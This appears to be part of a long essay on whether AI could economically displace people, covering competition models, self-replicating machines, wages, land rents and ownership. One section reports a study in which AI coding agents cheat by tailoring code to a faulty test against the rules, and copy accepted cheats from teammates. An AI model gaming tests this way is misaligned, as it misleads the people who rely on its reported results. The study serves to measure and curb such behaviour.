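Ecologists have a standard model of two species that compete for limited resources, the Lotka–Volterra equations. Let P be the number of people and M the number of machines:

dP/dt = rP × (1 − (P + aM) / K)

dM/dt = sM × (1 − (M + bP) / L)

Here r and s are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. K is the number of people the world could support without machines, and L is the number of machines it could support without people. a is how much room one machine takes from people, compared with one additional person, and b is how much room a person takes from machines.

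Both populations can persist together if a < K/L and b < L/K, meaning that each can grow from small numbers when the other has filled the world. If machines can do this and people can't, people die out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

Suppose the world could support 10 billion people or 1,000 billion machines. Let a be the amount of what people need that each machine takes up, as a fraction of what another person would take up. In this model, people survive only if a is less than 0.01. If a is 0.02, they die out. If a is 0.005, and people have no noticeable effect on machines, the two coexist, but the human population settles at 5 billion, half of what the world could support without machines.

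The growth rates r and s do not appear in the condition, so faster growth lets machines fill the world sooner but does not determine whether people can live there too. That depends on how much the needs of people and machines overlap. Both use land, energy and fresh water, which data centres often need for cooling. But machines do not eat, and they could operate in deserts or in space, where few people want to live. The value of a could stay small if machines grew mainly in such places, but it would be larger if they covered farmland with solar panels.

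Nature also has exceptions to competitive exclusion. In the "paradox of the plankton", many species of plankton live together on a small range of resources, although the simple theory predicts that only a few would survive. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson suggested in 1961 that conditions in the water change too quickly for any species to finish excluding the others. Changing conditions would help people only if some of the changes favoured them, because machines that were better at everything in all conditions would keep gaining.

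The equations also leave out property and trade. Unlike plankton, which cannot sell their sunlight, people can refuse to sell their land or charge a great deal for it. In an economy, prices would replace the fixed numbers a and b, as they do in economist Anton Korinek's model of competition between people and machines.

### A market that cannot recognise bad machines

Prices usually direct production towards what people will pay for. Ely and Szentes (2024) ask in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* whether prices would still do this if machines built more machines.

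The model economy has a fixed supply of electricity and machines that last for one round of production. Each machine's software contains a number, h. The machine turns its first h units of output into new machines with the same software, and the rest into goods for people. The ideal machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself exactly and everything else goes to people. People own the firms and the electricity, and can unplug any machine, but they cannot change the software.

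A copying error then produces a few machines with h slightly above 1, which make too many copies of themselves. The outcome depends on what buyers know:

- **Buyers can read the software.** They can refuse to pay for the faulty machines. Firms then have no reason to give such machines enough electricity to multiply, and an economy that serves people well can be stable.
- **Buyers cannot tell machines apart.** Faulty machines get as much electricity as good ones and outgrow them. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines, and people consume nothing.
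- **Buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine made.** However accurate the signal is, the only stable outcome is again that people consume nothing.

A nearly perfect signal does not help because very small faults are hard to detect. Suppose the signal is wrong by at most 0.1, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit, and that buyers scrap all the copies whenever the signal is too high to have come from a good machine. If a machine makes 5 per cent too many copies, buyers catch it one time in eight, and its descendants dwindle. If it makes 1 per cent too many, they catch it only one time in 200, so the number of its descendants still grows by about 0.5 per cent a round.

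More generally, Ely and Szentes show that a faulty machine multiplies by at least h × G(1 + a − h) per round, where a is the largest possible error in the signal and G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. This bound equals 1 when h = 1. When h rises slightly above 1, the number of copies grows faster than the chance of detection, so the bound rises above 1 and the fault spreads.

The theorem is about where the economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. In the example above, faulty machines would need about 1,900 rounds to grow from one in a million to one in a hundred. A signal ten times as accurate would slow the fastest-spreading ones about a hundredfold. The proof also requires the largest errors to be vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers who scrapped suspicious machines would catch even slightly faulty ones often enough to stop them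 from spreading.

A more important assumption is that every machine installs its own software on the machines it builds. Companies today can install software from a master copy and check that each installed copy matches it, so an error in one machine need not pass to the next. The model fits better if AI systems design their successors and nobody can tell from a design how a system will behave, because people would then have no master copy they could trust.

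Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. According to that theorem, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. In the model's bad outcome, the machines have no wish to harm people, and people still own everything, but machines and electricity are worth nothing. This suggests what might happen to people's wealth in the Production Web.

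### Cheating among AI agents

Existing AI agents copy one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among them, with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

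Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Most of this increase came from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

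Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12 per cent.

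These experiments show a harmful method spreading without any agent planning it. They show much less about selection among AI systems, because agents did not get more computing power or more copies of themselves by cheating, and the underlying models never changed. The cheating often did not last either. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rules on the second problem.

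Cheating would last longer if developers trained new models on accepted work that contained cheats, but Vaid did not test this. Customers could also select for cheating. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A company that chose its AI system by counting accepted solutions to these problems would have rejected Opus 5.5. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove much of the reward for cheating.

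### Can people decide what succeeds?

Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to animal breeders. Many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive ones reproduce. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build on, and they have good reasons to avoid deceitful ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. But the two see no reason to expect ordinary market competition to produce the same traits.

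Breeders do not need to understand everything about what they breed, and for centuries they did not know about DNA. But they do need to notice the traits they want to avoid. Some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous. Harris shows that if both real ability and fooling human evaluators add to a system's success, selection will favour deception as well as ability. He suggests basing success on objective measures instead of human judgement. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds that if a measure is mistaken, self-improving systems might reach the behaviour it favours sooner, without correcting the mistake.

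Boudry and Friederich reply that selection could produce deceptive systems gradually only if each generation became slightly worse without its designers noticing and responding, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this. Ely and Szentes's small faults are one way this could happen, since buyers in their model judge one machine at a time and miss the faults. But a government that looked at the whole economy would see the output of machines rising while the shops emptied, so the faults could spread only if nobody acted on that information.

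The comparison with breeders is less reassuring about displacement, because those in the breeder's role may want AI systems that leave people out. A company can cut its payroll with an obedient AI system and has no use for an aggressive one. Tractors have no drives at all, yet farmers replaced horses with them.

Regulation can change what competition favours. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers have a personal stake in safety, since an unsafe plane could kill them. Customers of an automated company get lower prices while its former employees bear the loss, so customers are unlikely to demand that the company keep its staff.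 Protecting those jobs would therefore depend more on laws than airline safety did.

The Price equation, a general formula for selection that Harris uses, gives an idea of how much work that is:

change in the average of a trait = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change between parents and offspring

Here z is the trait, f is the success of each variant, and f̄ is the average success. The first term, a covariance, is negative if variants with more of the trait do worse. The second term covers changes that designers make from one generation to the next, with each parent weighted by its success.

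Suppose that firms with human reviewers and firms without them each make up half of the economy. In one round, the firms without reviewers grow by 20 per cent and the others do not grow, so the share with reviewers falls to about 45 per cent. To restore it to half, a government would have to make a twelfth of the firms without reviewers, measured by size, hire some, and repeat this every round. Alternatively, it could tax the firms without reviewers until they had no advantage, which would make the first term zero. But a tax in one country would not remove the advantage of firms in another, which is why governments relax their rules in Critch's Version 1c.

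Something can spread through competition without harming people. Wheat and dogs have flourished because people find them useful, and so far AI products have spread largely for the same reason. An AI-run firm that depends on human customers has to offer them something they want. This protection weakens as other AI-run firms make up more of its customers, and it doesn't cover people who have nothing left to pay with.

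## Could people be priced out of land, energy and food?

The companies in Critch's Production Web could have bought, rather than seized, the farmland and water that people run out of. If a data-centre operator offers more for a field than a farmer can earn from it, the landowner sells. Whether this could go far enough to kill people depends on what they would earn in an economy full of machines and what food would cost.

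In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), the economist Anton Korinek uses horses as an example of a similar displacement. For centuries horses and people depended on each other, until tractors made horses useless on farms. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell without anyone planning it, because farmers stopped breeding horses whose work was worth less than their keep. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production in the same way. In Korinek's model, though, the outcome for people depends mostly on whether they own land, which horses did not.

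### People and machines in one equation

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both people and machines as agents that supply labour and absorb resources. Economists usually treat people as workers and consumers, and machines as tools that people invest in. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes him as saying "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". A machine can count as an "artificially intelligent agent" without being conscious or wanting anything. Korinek suggests that large technology companies are early examples, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have little control.

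In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = T^α × (AₚP + AₘM)^(1−α)

P is the number of people and M the number of machines. Aₚ and Aₘ are the amounts of work each person and each machine does. T is a fixed factor, an input such as land or energy that investment cannot expand, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. The equation adds human work to machine work, so a machine can replace a person at any task.

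Each population then grows or shrinks according to what its members absorb. At the subsistence level, s, it stays the same size. For people, one version of this law of motion is

P(next period) = min(1, x/sₚ) × (1 + n) × P

where x is what each person gets and n is the growth rate when nobody goes short. If n is 1 per cent and people get only 90 per cent of what they need, the population falls by about 9 per cent in one period. Getting more than they need does not make it grow any faster, so the equation allows for rich countries with small families.

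Korinek uses "frontier" for the combinations of people and machines that the economy can just sustain, where total upkeep equals total output: sₚP + sₘM = Y. Unproductive machines need more upkeep than they add in output, so each one reduces the number of people the economy can support. Once (1−α) × Aₘ/sₘ exceeds Aₚ/sₚ, machines add enough output to support additional people as well. If α is 0.3, a machine must do about 43 per cent more work than a person for the same upkeep to reach this point.

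Even above that threshold, machines can crowd people out. The table assumes that a machine does ten times as much work as a person for the same upkeep, and that any land people don't own belongs to machines, or to AI-run companies that spend the rent on more machines. It gives the populations at which people and machines both just subsist, where 1 is the number of people the world could support without machines.

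| Share of land that people own | Number of people | Wage, as a share of subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 10% |
| 50% | 24 | 8% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 7% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 7% |
| 0% | 0 | 7% |

The wage in every row is too low to live on. In the top row, people get a tenth of what they need from wages and the rest from rent. If the population stayed at 1 instead of rising to 31, each person would have about 28 times what they need. The bottom row has the same technology and a larger economy, but people die out.

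The economy's position on the frontier therefore depends on who controls the fixed factor. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) lists several ways machines could gain resources. In a market, they could accumulate them by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they could use superior intelligence to extract payments, or use brute force. Using force would be a takeover, but slowly accumulating property would be displacement.

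If machines keep becoming more productive, Korinek's general result is that human wages and the human population both tend to zero, with three exceptions:

- AI systems own nothing, so all rents go to people.
- AI systems have no use for the fixed factors that go into the goods people consume.
- AI systems need something that only people can make.

The last exception is hard to reconcile with machines that can do any work. The exception about fixed factors could hold in part, since servers can be built in deserts rather than on farmland, but producing food and running computers both take energy. Most of the protection would have to come from owning property. In the example, property would keep people alive, but their wages would keep falling as machines improved.

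### A thousandfold increase in labour

Korinek's model describes where the two populations end up. The effect on prices along the way is easier to see with total labour in a single term. Let

Y = A × L^0.7 × T^0.3

where L is all labour, human and artificial, T is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, and a hectare of land earns what one more hectare adds. That gives

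wage = 0.7 × A × (T/L)^0.3

rent = 0.3 × A × (L/T)^0.7

Now suppose AI increases total labour 1,000-fold. The table compares the starting point with two outcomes, one with the same technology and one with technology good enough to restore the old wage.

| | At the start | 1,000 times the labour | The same, with A 7.9 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 1 | 126 | 1,000 |
| **Wage, in goods** | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
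| **Rent per hectare** | 1 | 126 | 1,000 |
| **Wage, in land** | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Output is 126 times higher, but the wage falls to about 13 per cent of its old level because each worker has a thousandth as much land to work with. Better technology (a higher A) can make up for this in most goods. It does not change the ratio of wages to rents in the bottom row of the table, because it raises both by the same proportion. A year's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, however advanced the technology.

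An American who earns $60,000 a year could rent about 150 hectares of average cropland, at roughly $400 a hectare. If pay fell a thousandfold relative to rents, the same worker could rent only 0.15 hectares. The world now has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so the worker's entire pay would rent slightly less land than it takes to feed one person today. If a hectare produced ten times as much food, 0.15 hectares would be plenty.

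The result also depends on how important land is to production. An exponent of 0.3 gives landowners 30 per cent of all income, which is a lot for a modern economy. With an exponent of 0.1, wages would fall only by half, but rents would rise 501-fold, so the amount of land a wage could rent would still fall 1,000-fold.

The assumption that AI can perfectly substitute for human labour matters more. If some essential task still required a person, such as signing a document by law, people's time would become the bottleneck and wages could rise enormously. The example also assumes that AI labour uses the same land as people. Machines on the seabed or in orbit would add to output without driving up the price of farmland.

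Finally, investors would stop adding AI workers once an extra one earned less than it cost to build and run, so the wages of the people they replace would not fall below that cost. If technology stays the same, a 1,000-fold increase in labour therefore requires AI workers that cost less than 13 per cent of the old human wage.

### Will wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably lower the floor on wages below what people can live on. He defines AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical ones and any new ones. Before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly, so population growth pushed wages down to what a worker needed to survive. They went no lower, because workers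 who earned less starved and labour became scarcer. If AGI can do the work, labour does not become scarcer when people starve, and the floor drops to what it takes to run an AGI.

A machine that does a person's work could cost very little to run. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 24 cents at a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few people could feed themselves on that. Barnett adds that a machine as energy-efficient as a person would still get more done, since it would not tire or lose concentration. The comparison leaves out the cost of the hardware, but it illustrates why having a body that is expensive to maintain is a disadvantage when selling labour.

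Barnett expects ordinary physical capital to be the scarce factor in the short run. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge effort and many permits. A large and sudden increase in AGI workers could therefore leave them short of factories and roads. But AGI could also build infrastructure and invent things. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation outpaced population growth and raised wages, and Barnett thinks this could happen again and last for many years.

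He doubts it could last for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit growth, and each additional worker pushes wages down again.

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements rather than results calculated from the equations, and they allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AGI to manage things.

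The argument about limits is much stronger evidence that wages will fall eventually than that they will fall by 2125. A century of 1 per cent growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which no law of physics rules out. For wages to fall within a century, either innovation would have to be so fast that it soon uses up what there is to discover, or AI labour would have to grow faster than innovation can offset. The second is easy to imagine. If labour grew by 30 per cent a year in the equation above, technology would have to improve by about 8 per cent a year just to keep wages level, whereas rich countries have typically managed around 1 per cent.

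*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the race between automation and capital accumulation in more detail. It divides work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. If enough difficult tasks always remain for people, wages can rise indefinitely, because capital accumulates and makes the remaining human work more valuable. This is no longer possible once the model includes an input in fixed supply. In a simulation where minerals or other raw materials receive 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce relative to capital, even though machines never take over every task. The fixed supply of raw materials slows investment, so automation overtakes capital accumulation.

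From then on, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital that could replace it. In the long run, this equals the return savers need to keep investing, plus the cost of wear and tear. Wages in this model collapse to that level but fall no further, and Korinek and Suh do not show that it is too low to live on.

The same simulation keeps the general level of technology constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research and leave out the fixed factor, technology improves faster and faster, and wages soar with it. They expect fixed factors to eventually limit research too, but they do not model both forces together, so their work does not show when one would overtake the other. They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that society might reserve for people. Enough of these would keep wages growing. Holding back automation in this way sacrifices little output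 at first, but in their simulation the loss eventually rises to nearly all the output the economy could have had.

A common objection to all these forecasts is that companies cannot prosper if nobody has wages to spend. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Alex Imas's blog, illustrates this with an economy of fish and coconuts. Machines could produce 10,000 of them, but the owners want only 200 and nobody else can pay, so most machines stand idle. Korinek disagrees that an economy needs people for demand, because automated companies could sell to one another, as they do in Alexander's ascended economy. The objection is also awkward to raise against forecasts of higher land prices. Idle machines would not add to demand for land, so if the owners really wanted nothing more, people without jobs could catch their own fish.

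### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists are less worried, usually because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up less than the other would, even if one is better at everything. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post that he republished with clarifications in 2026, applies this principle to people and AI.

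Suppose one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by acting as a doctor, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour and has no other productive work available. Together they produce $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and $2,200 if the AI does engineering while the human sees the patient, so the human keeps the job despite producing only a fifth as much as the AI would in it.

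Smith argues that such jobs could pay better than they do now, since a society made rich by AI would readily spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. Critics respond that computing will become so cheap that none of this matters. He answers that the richer society becomes, the more valuable AI's best uses will be, so using it for anything else will always mean giving up something valuable.

The two produce $2,200 together, but the principle doesn't determine how much of that the human receives. Barnett points out that the principle is consistent with wages too low to buy enough food. In the example, the human's income depends on computing power being scarce. If anyone could buy another unit of computing power for $10, a patient could get the appointment worth $1,000 for $10, and nobody would pay the human more than about $2 for one worth a fifth as much. The human would still have a comparative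 advantage in medicine and would still have work at about $2 an appointment.

Comparative advantage guarantees that trading leaves both sides at least as well off as not trading. That is reassuring mainly for people who could feed themselves without trade. Someone who owns no land would have no income without trade, so even a very low wage would satisfy the guarantee.

Smith's case for good jobs depends on something limiting the amount of AI without also limiting people. His main candidate is computing power, which human brains do not need. Energy does not meet this condition because people and AI both need it. If owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more AI, he writes, it might make economic sense to starve people to get the energy. He explains the fate of horses in the same way. Their feed became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and grooms' time, and both could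 earn more in other uses.

He doubts that energy will become the only limit. He argues that something else must be limiting computing, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But newer factories also produce far more computing power, which has become cheaper despite their cost, and this weakens his evidence. Korinek and Suh also expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks for a while, but they class them as things that investment can expand, unlike land, minerals and sunlight.

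In the 2026 version, Smith says outright that the economic danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he favours some legal limit on data centres. So he and Barnett disagree less about the theory than about which input will run short. People can keep well-paid jobs if the scarce input is chips, but comparative advantage will not protect their wages if it is land or energy.

Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About the Horses?* defends the optimistic view without Smith's emphasis on limits. Tabarrok argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital, and that an extra person frees AI systems to specialise in what they do best. One commenter replied that the extra person would only get in the way, because the number of AI systems isn't limited and the money that keeps a person alive could build and run a better worker. Freeing an AI system is valuable only while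 making another is expensive.

### Could people carry on without AI?

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) offers a more rigorous case for optimism. It assumes that computing power grows without limit and that some finite amount of it can do any job. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science. People may keep other work, like hospitality or live performance, and may also work alongside AI.

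In the long run, a person in this economy earns at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. All human brains would then make up less than a trillionth of a trillionth of total computing power, and labour's share of income would fall to almost zero.

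Total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went on producing as they always had, earning their old wages. A competitive market already uses workers where they produce most, so the move could not increase total output. The workers must therefore be earning at least their old wages in the AI economy. This result applies only to total wages, and some individuals would lose heavily when AI learned the last task that only they could do.

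Restrepo notes, however, that this argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land, they have to compete for it with the AI economy, and in the example with 1,000 times the labour their rent would be 126 times higher. Restrepo expects AI to help by expanding the supply of land and energy, but says that even if it did not, wages and land rents combined would still rise.

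In the example, wages make up 0.7 of an output of 1 before AI, and rents make up 0.3. Afterwards, the original workers earn 0.09 in total, and rents come to nearly 38. Everyone would be far richer if they all owned equal shares of the land, but people with only their labour to sell would lose 87 per cent of their income.

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Scarce inputs that human work can't readily produce, such as rare earth minerals, may still limit growth. Restrepo's results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also object to his starting point, a world with no automation. Going from today's partial automation to full automation might leave workers worse off, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert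 part of a job.

Experts disagree widely about wages. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, whereas Barnett gives a 2 in 3 chance that wages will be below subsistence by 2125. Much of the difference comes from land and energy, which limit growth in Barnett's long-run argument but not in Restrepo's model. Neither view is based on a model that includes both rapid innovation and scarce land. Without such a model, the case for a collapse in wages is strong only if AI can replace people completely, for less than it costs them to subsist, while competing with them for inputs whose supply nobody can increase.

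### From low wages to death

Even then, a wage below subsistence kills only people who have no other way to obtain food. Children and pensioners already live without earning wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because investments, government support and charity could keep people comfortable after their wages collapsed. But he does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

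In a market economy, people can go hungry even when the land around them is productive. Smith mentions the famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century, which cash crops are thought to have made worse. Distant buyers could pay more for the harvest than local people could. India's British rulers did not answer to those who were starving, so the famine illustrates the danger of low incomes combined with an indifferent government.

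Even in an economy 126 times as large as today's, keeping people alive would not be trivially cheap if food still depended on land, because land would become more expensive as the economy grew. Suppose that people's food takes up a tenth of all land. In the example, where land earns 30 per cent of income, the rent on that tenth is 3 per cent of output, whether output grows 126-fold or a million-fold. Even if landowners received all income, a tenth of the land would cost a tenth of output. Rich countries already spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and benefits, so the sum is affordable. But people must either own that tenth of the land or rely on its owners to keep feeding them.

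## Would owning the machines protect people?

People own the world's land, factories and data centres. If they keep this property, they will receive the income from AI's work, even if AI takes every job and wages collapse. They could then outbid machines for food and land, or decline to sell.

Tom Davidson objects to the paper by Kulveit and co-authors in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, these may fall to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments could tax over half of it and give the money to people.

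Owners would not need to understand the new economy either. Davidson says he could compete by letting his AI systems make as much money for him as possible, with no oversight. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, and each person's share of the world's wealth stays about the same.

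Most people own too little for ownership to protect them much. The economist Philip Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public stock held by households, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Davidson accepts that economic power would become very concentrated, but argues that some people would keep it, provided their AI advisers do not sabotage them.

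### Can owners keep up with a changing economy?

Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a rapidly changing economy through an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list. He cited a post by Beren Millidge (2024), *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power. Growth came mainly from factories, railways and other new businesses, so someone with a stake in every existing estate would have missed it. An index of today's large companies would also miss most start-ups, and a start-up that needs little capital can grow without selling outsiders a large stake.

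Millidge adds that even small losses to newcomers compound. A landlord who doesn't know how profitable a factory will be cannot charge rent that captures all of the profit, so the factory's founder keeps some and invests it. If newcomers capture 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners capture less than half of new value. At exactly half, their share would fall to about 3 per cent after five rounds.

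One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied with a list of dynasties that lost everything. A third objected that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were working for themselves, whereas AI systems aligned with their owners would be working for those owners. It would be as if aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had that share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Millidge's leak therefore transfers wealth from people to AI only if some AI systems keep what they earn.

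David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. This exclusion is growing. According to Trammell, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Another participant in the discussion replied that the same rules shut out most AI systems too. The rules help people who are allowed to invest pull ahead of those who are not, which is roughly what Davidson predicts anyway.

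### Income without control

Shares and title deeds have value only while someone enforces them. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that its enforcement ultimately depends on the state's power. Taxes and benefits also depend on the state. Davidson asked why this should be more worrying than it is today, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

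Kulveit also argued that people could receive income in name while having little say over it. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had real influence over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today he has almost no influence. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their powers peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. On that account, the change looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence, though the title still outlasted the power that once came with it.

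Shareholders already have a milder version of this problem. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a business than its investors do, and that someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers that think faster than people would widen this knowledge gap, so people could lose practical control of the economy long before they lost ownership of it.

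How much control people keep depends partly on how governments share out the proceeds of AI. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals on a scale. A basic income gives citizens money but no control over the machines beyond their votes in elections. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can vote directly, and their dividends continue even if the company moves abroad. At the far end, each citizen holds a switch that can turn off a piece of equipment, so that people can withhold machines the way strikers withhold labour. Trammell and Ho include the switches mainly to illustrate the principle, and warn that building them into critical infrastructure could be very dangerous.

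### What spending does to people's share

Even if everyone earns the same return, owners who spend part of their wealth fall behind those who spend nothing. Suppose that people and AI-run entities both earn a return r, that people spend a share c of their wealth each year, and that the entities reinvest everything. People's growth rate is then lower by c, so the earlier formula for two competing groups becomes, after t years,

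people's wealth / entities' wealth = starting ratio × exp(−ct)

The ratio halves every ln 2 / c years whatever the return, or about every 23 years if people spend 3 per cent a year. The table gives people's share of all wealth if the entities start with 1 per cent of it.

| Share of wealth that people spend each year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
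| 1% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| 3% | 96% | 83% | 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 89% | 40% | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

People could become much richer in the meantime. If they earned 5 per cent a year on their wealth and spent 3 per cent of it, their wealth would grow about 400-fold in 300 years, even as their share of all wealth fell to 1 per cent. They could buy far more of anything that machines can mass-produce. But if land prices rose in line with total wealth, their entire fortune would buy only about a hundredth of the land it could have bought at the start. People who already owned enough land and never sold it would be safe from this, as long as they could pay any taxes on it.

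This result depends on the assumption that people spend a constant share of their wealth. If they instead spent a constant amount, equal to 3 per cent of their initial wealth, and earned 10 per cent a year, the ratio would fall by 30 per cent and then level off. If they spent half their income and returns rose to 30 per cent, they would spend 15 per cent of their wealth a year, and the ratio would halve in less than five years. Trammell expects nearly everything to end up with those who start rich and save the most. Some of them could be people, though a person would have to be extraordinarily thrifty to keep up with an entity that never spends.

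Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest each year. This would give people a lasting income but would not preserve their share of total wealth. If people spent all the interest, their wealth would stay the same while the entities' wealth kept growing. At a return of 10 per cent, the ratio of people's wealth to the entities' would halve about every seven years.

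A tax of 3 per cent a year on the entities' wealth, with the proceeds going to people, would more than cancel the advantage in the 3 per cent example. Governments could also require the entities to spend more. The United States already requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, and Trammell suggests a similar rule for individuals, to stop the wealth of the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else's. He warns that a 5 per cent minimum would have little effect if returns were many times higher.

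### Could AI-run organisations own anything?

All this matters only if AI-run entities can hold wealth without passing it on to people. AI systems cannot currently own property in their own names, and some American legislators want to keep it that way. According to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or contain related provisions, and four of these states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed one. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from legal personhood and, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025),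 from owning property or managing a company.

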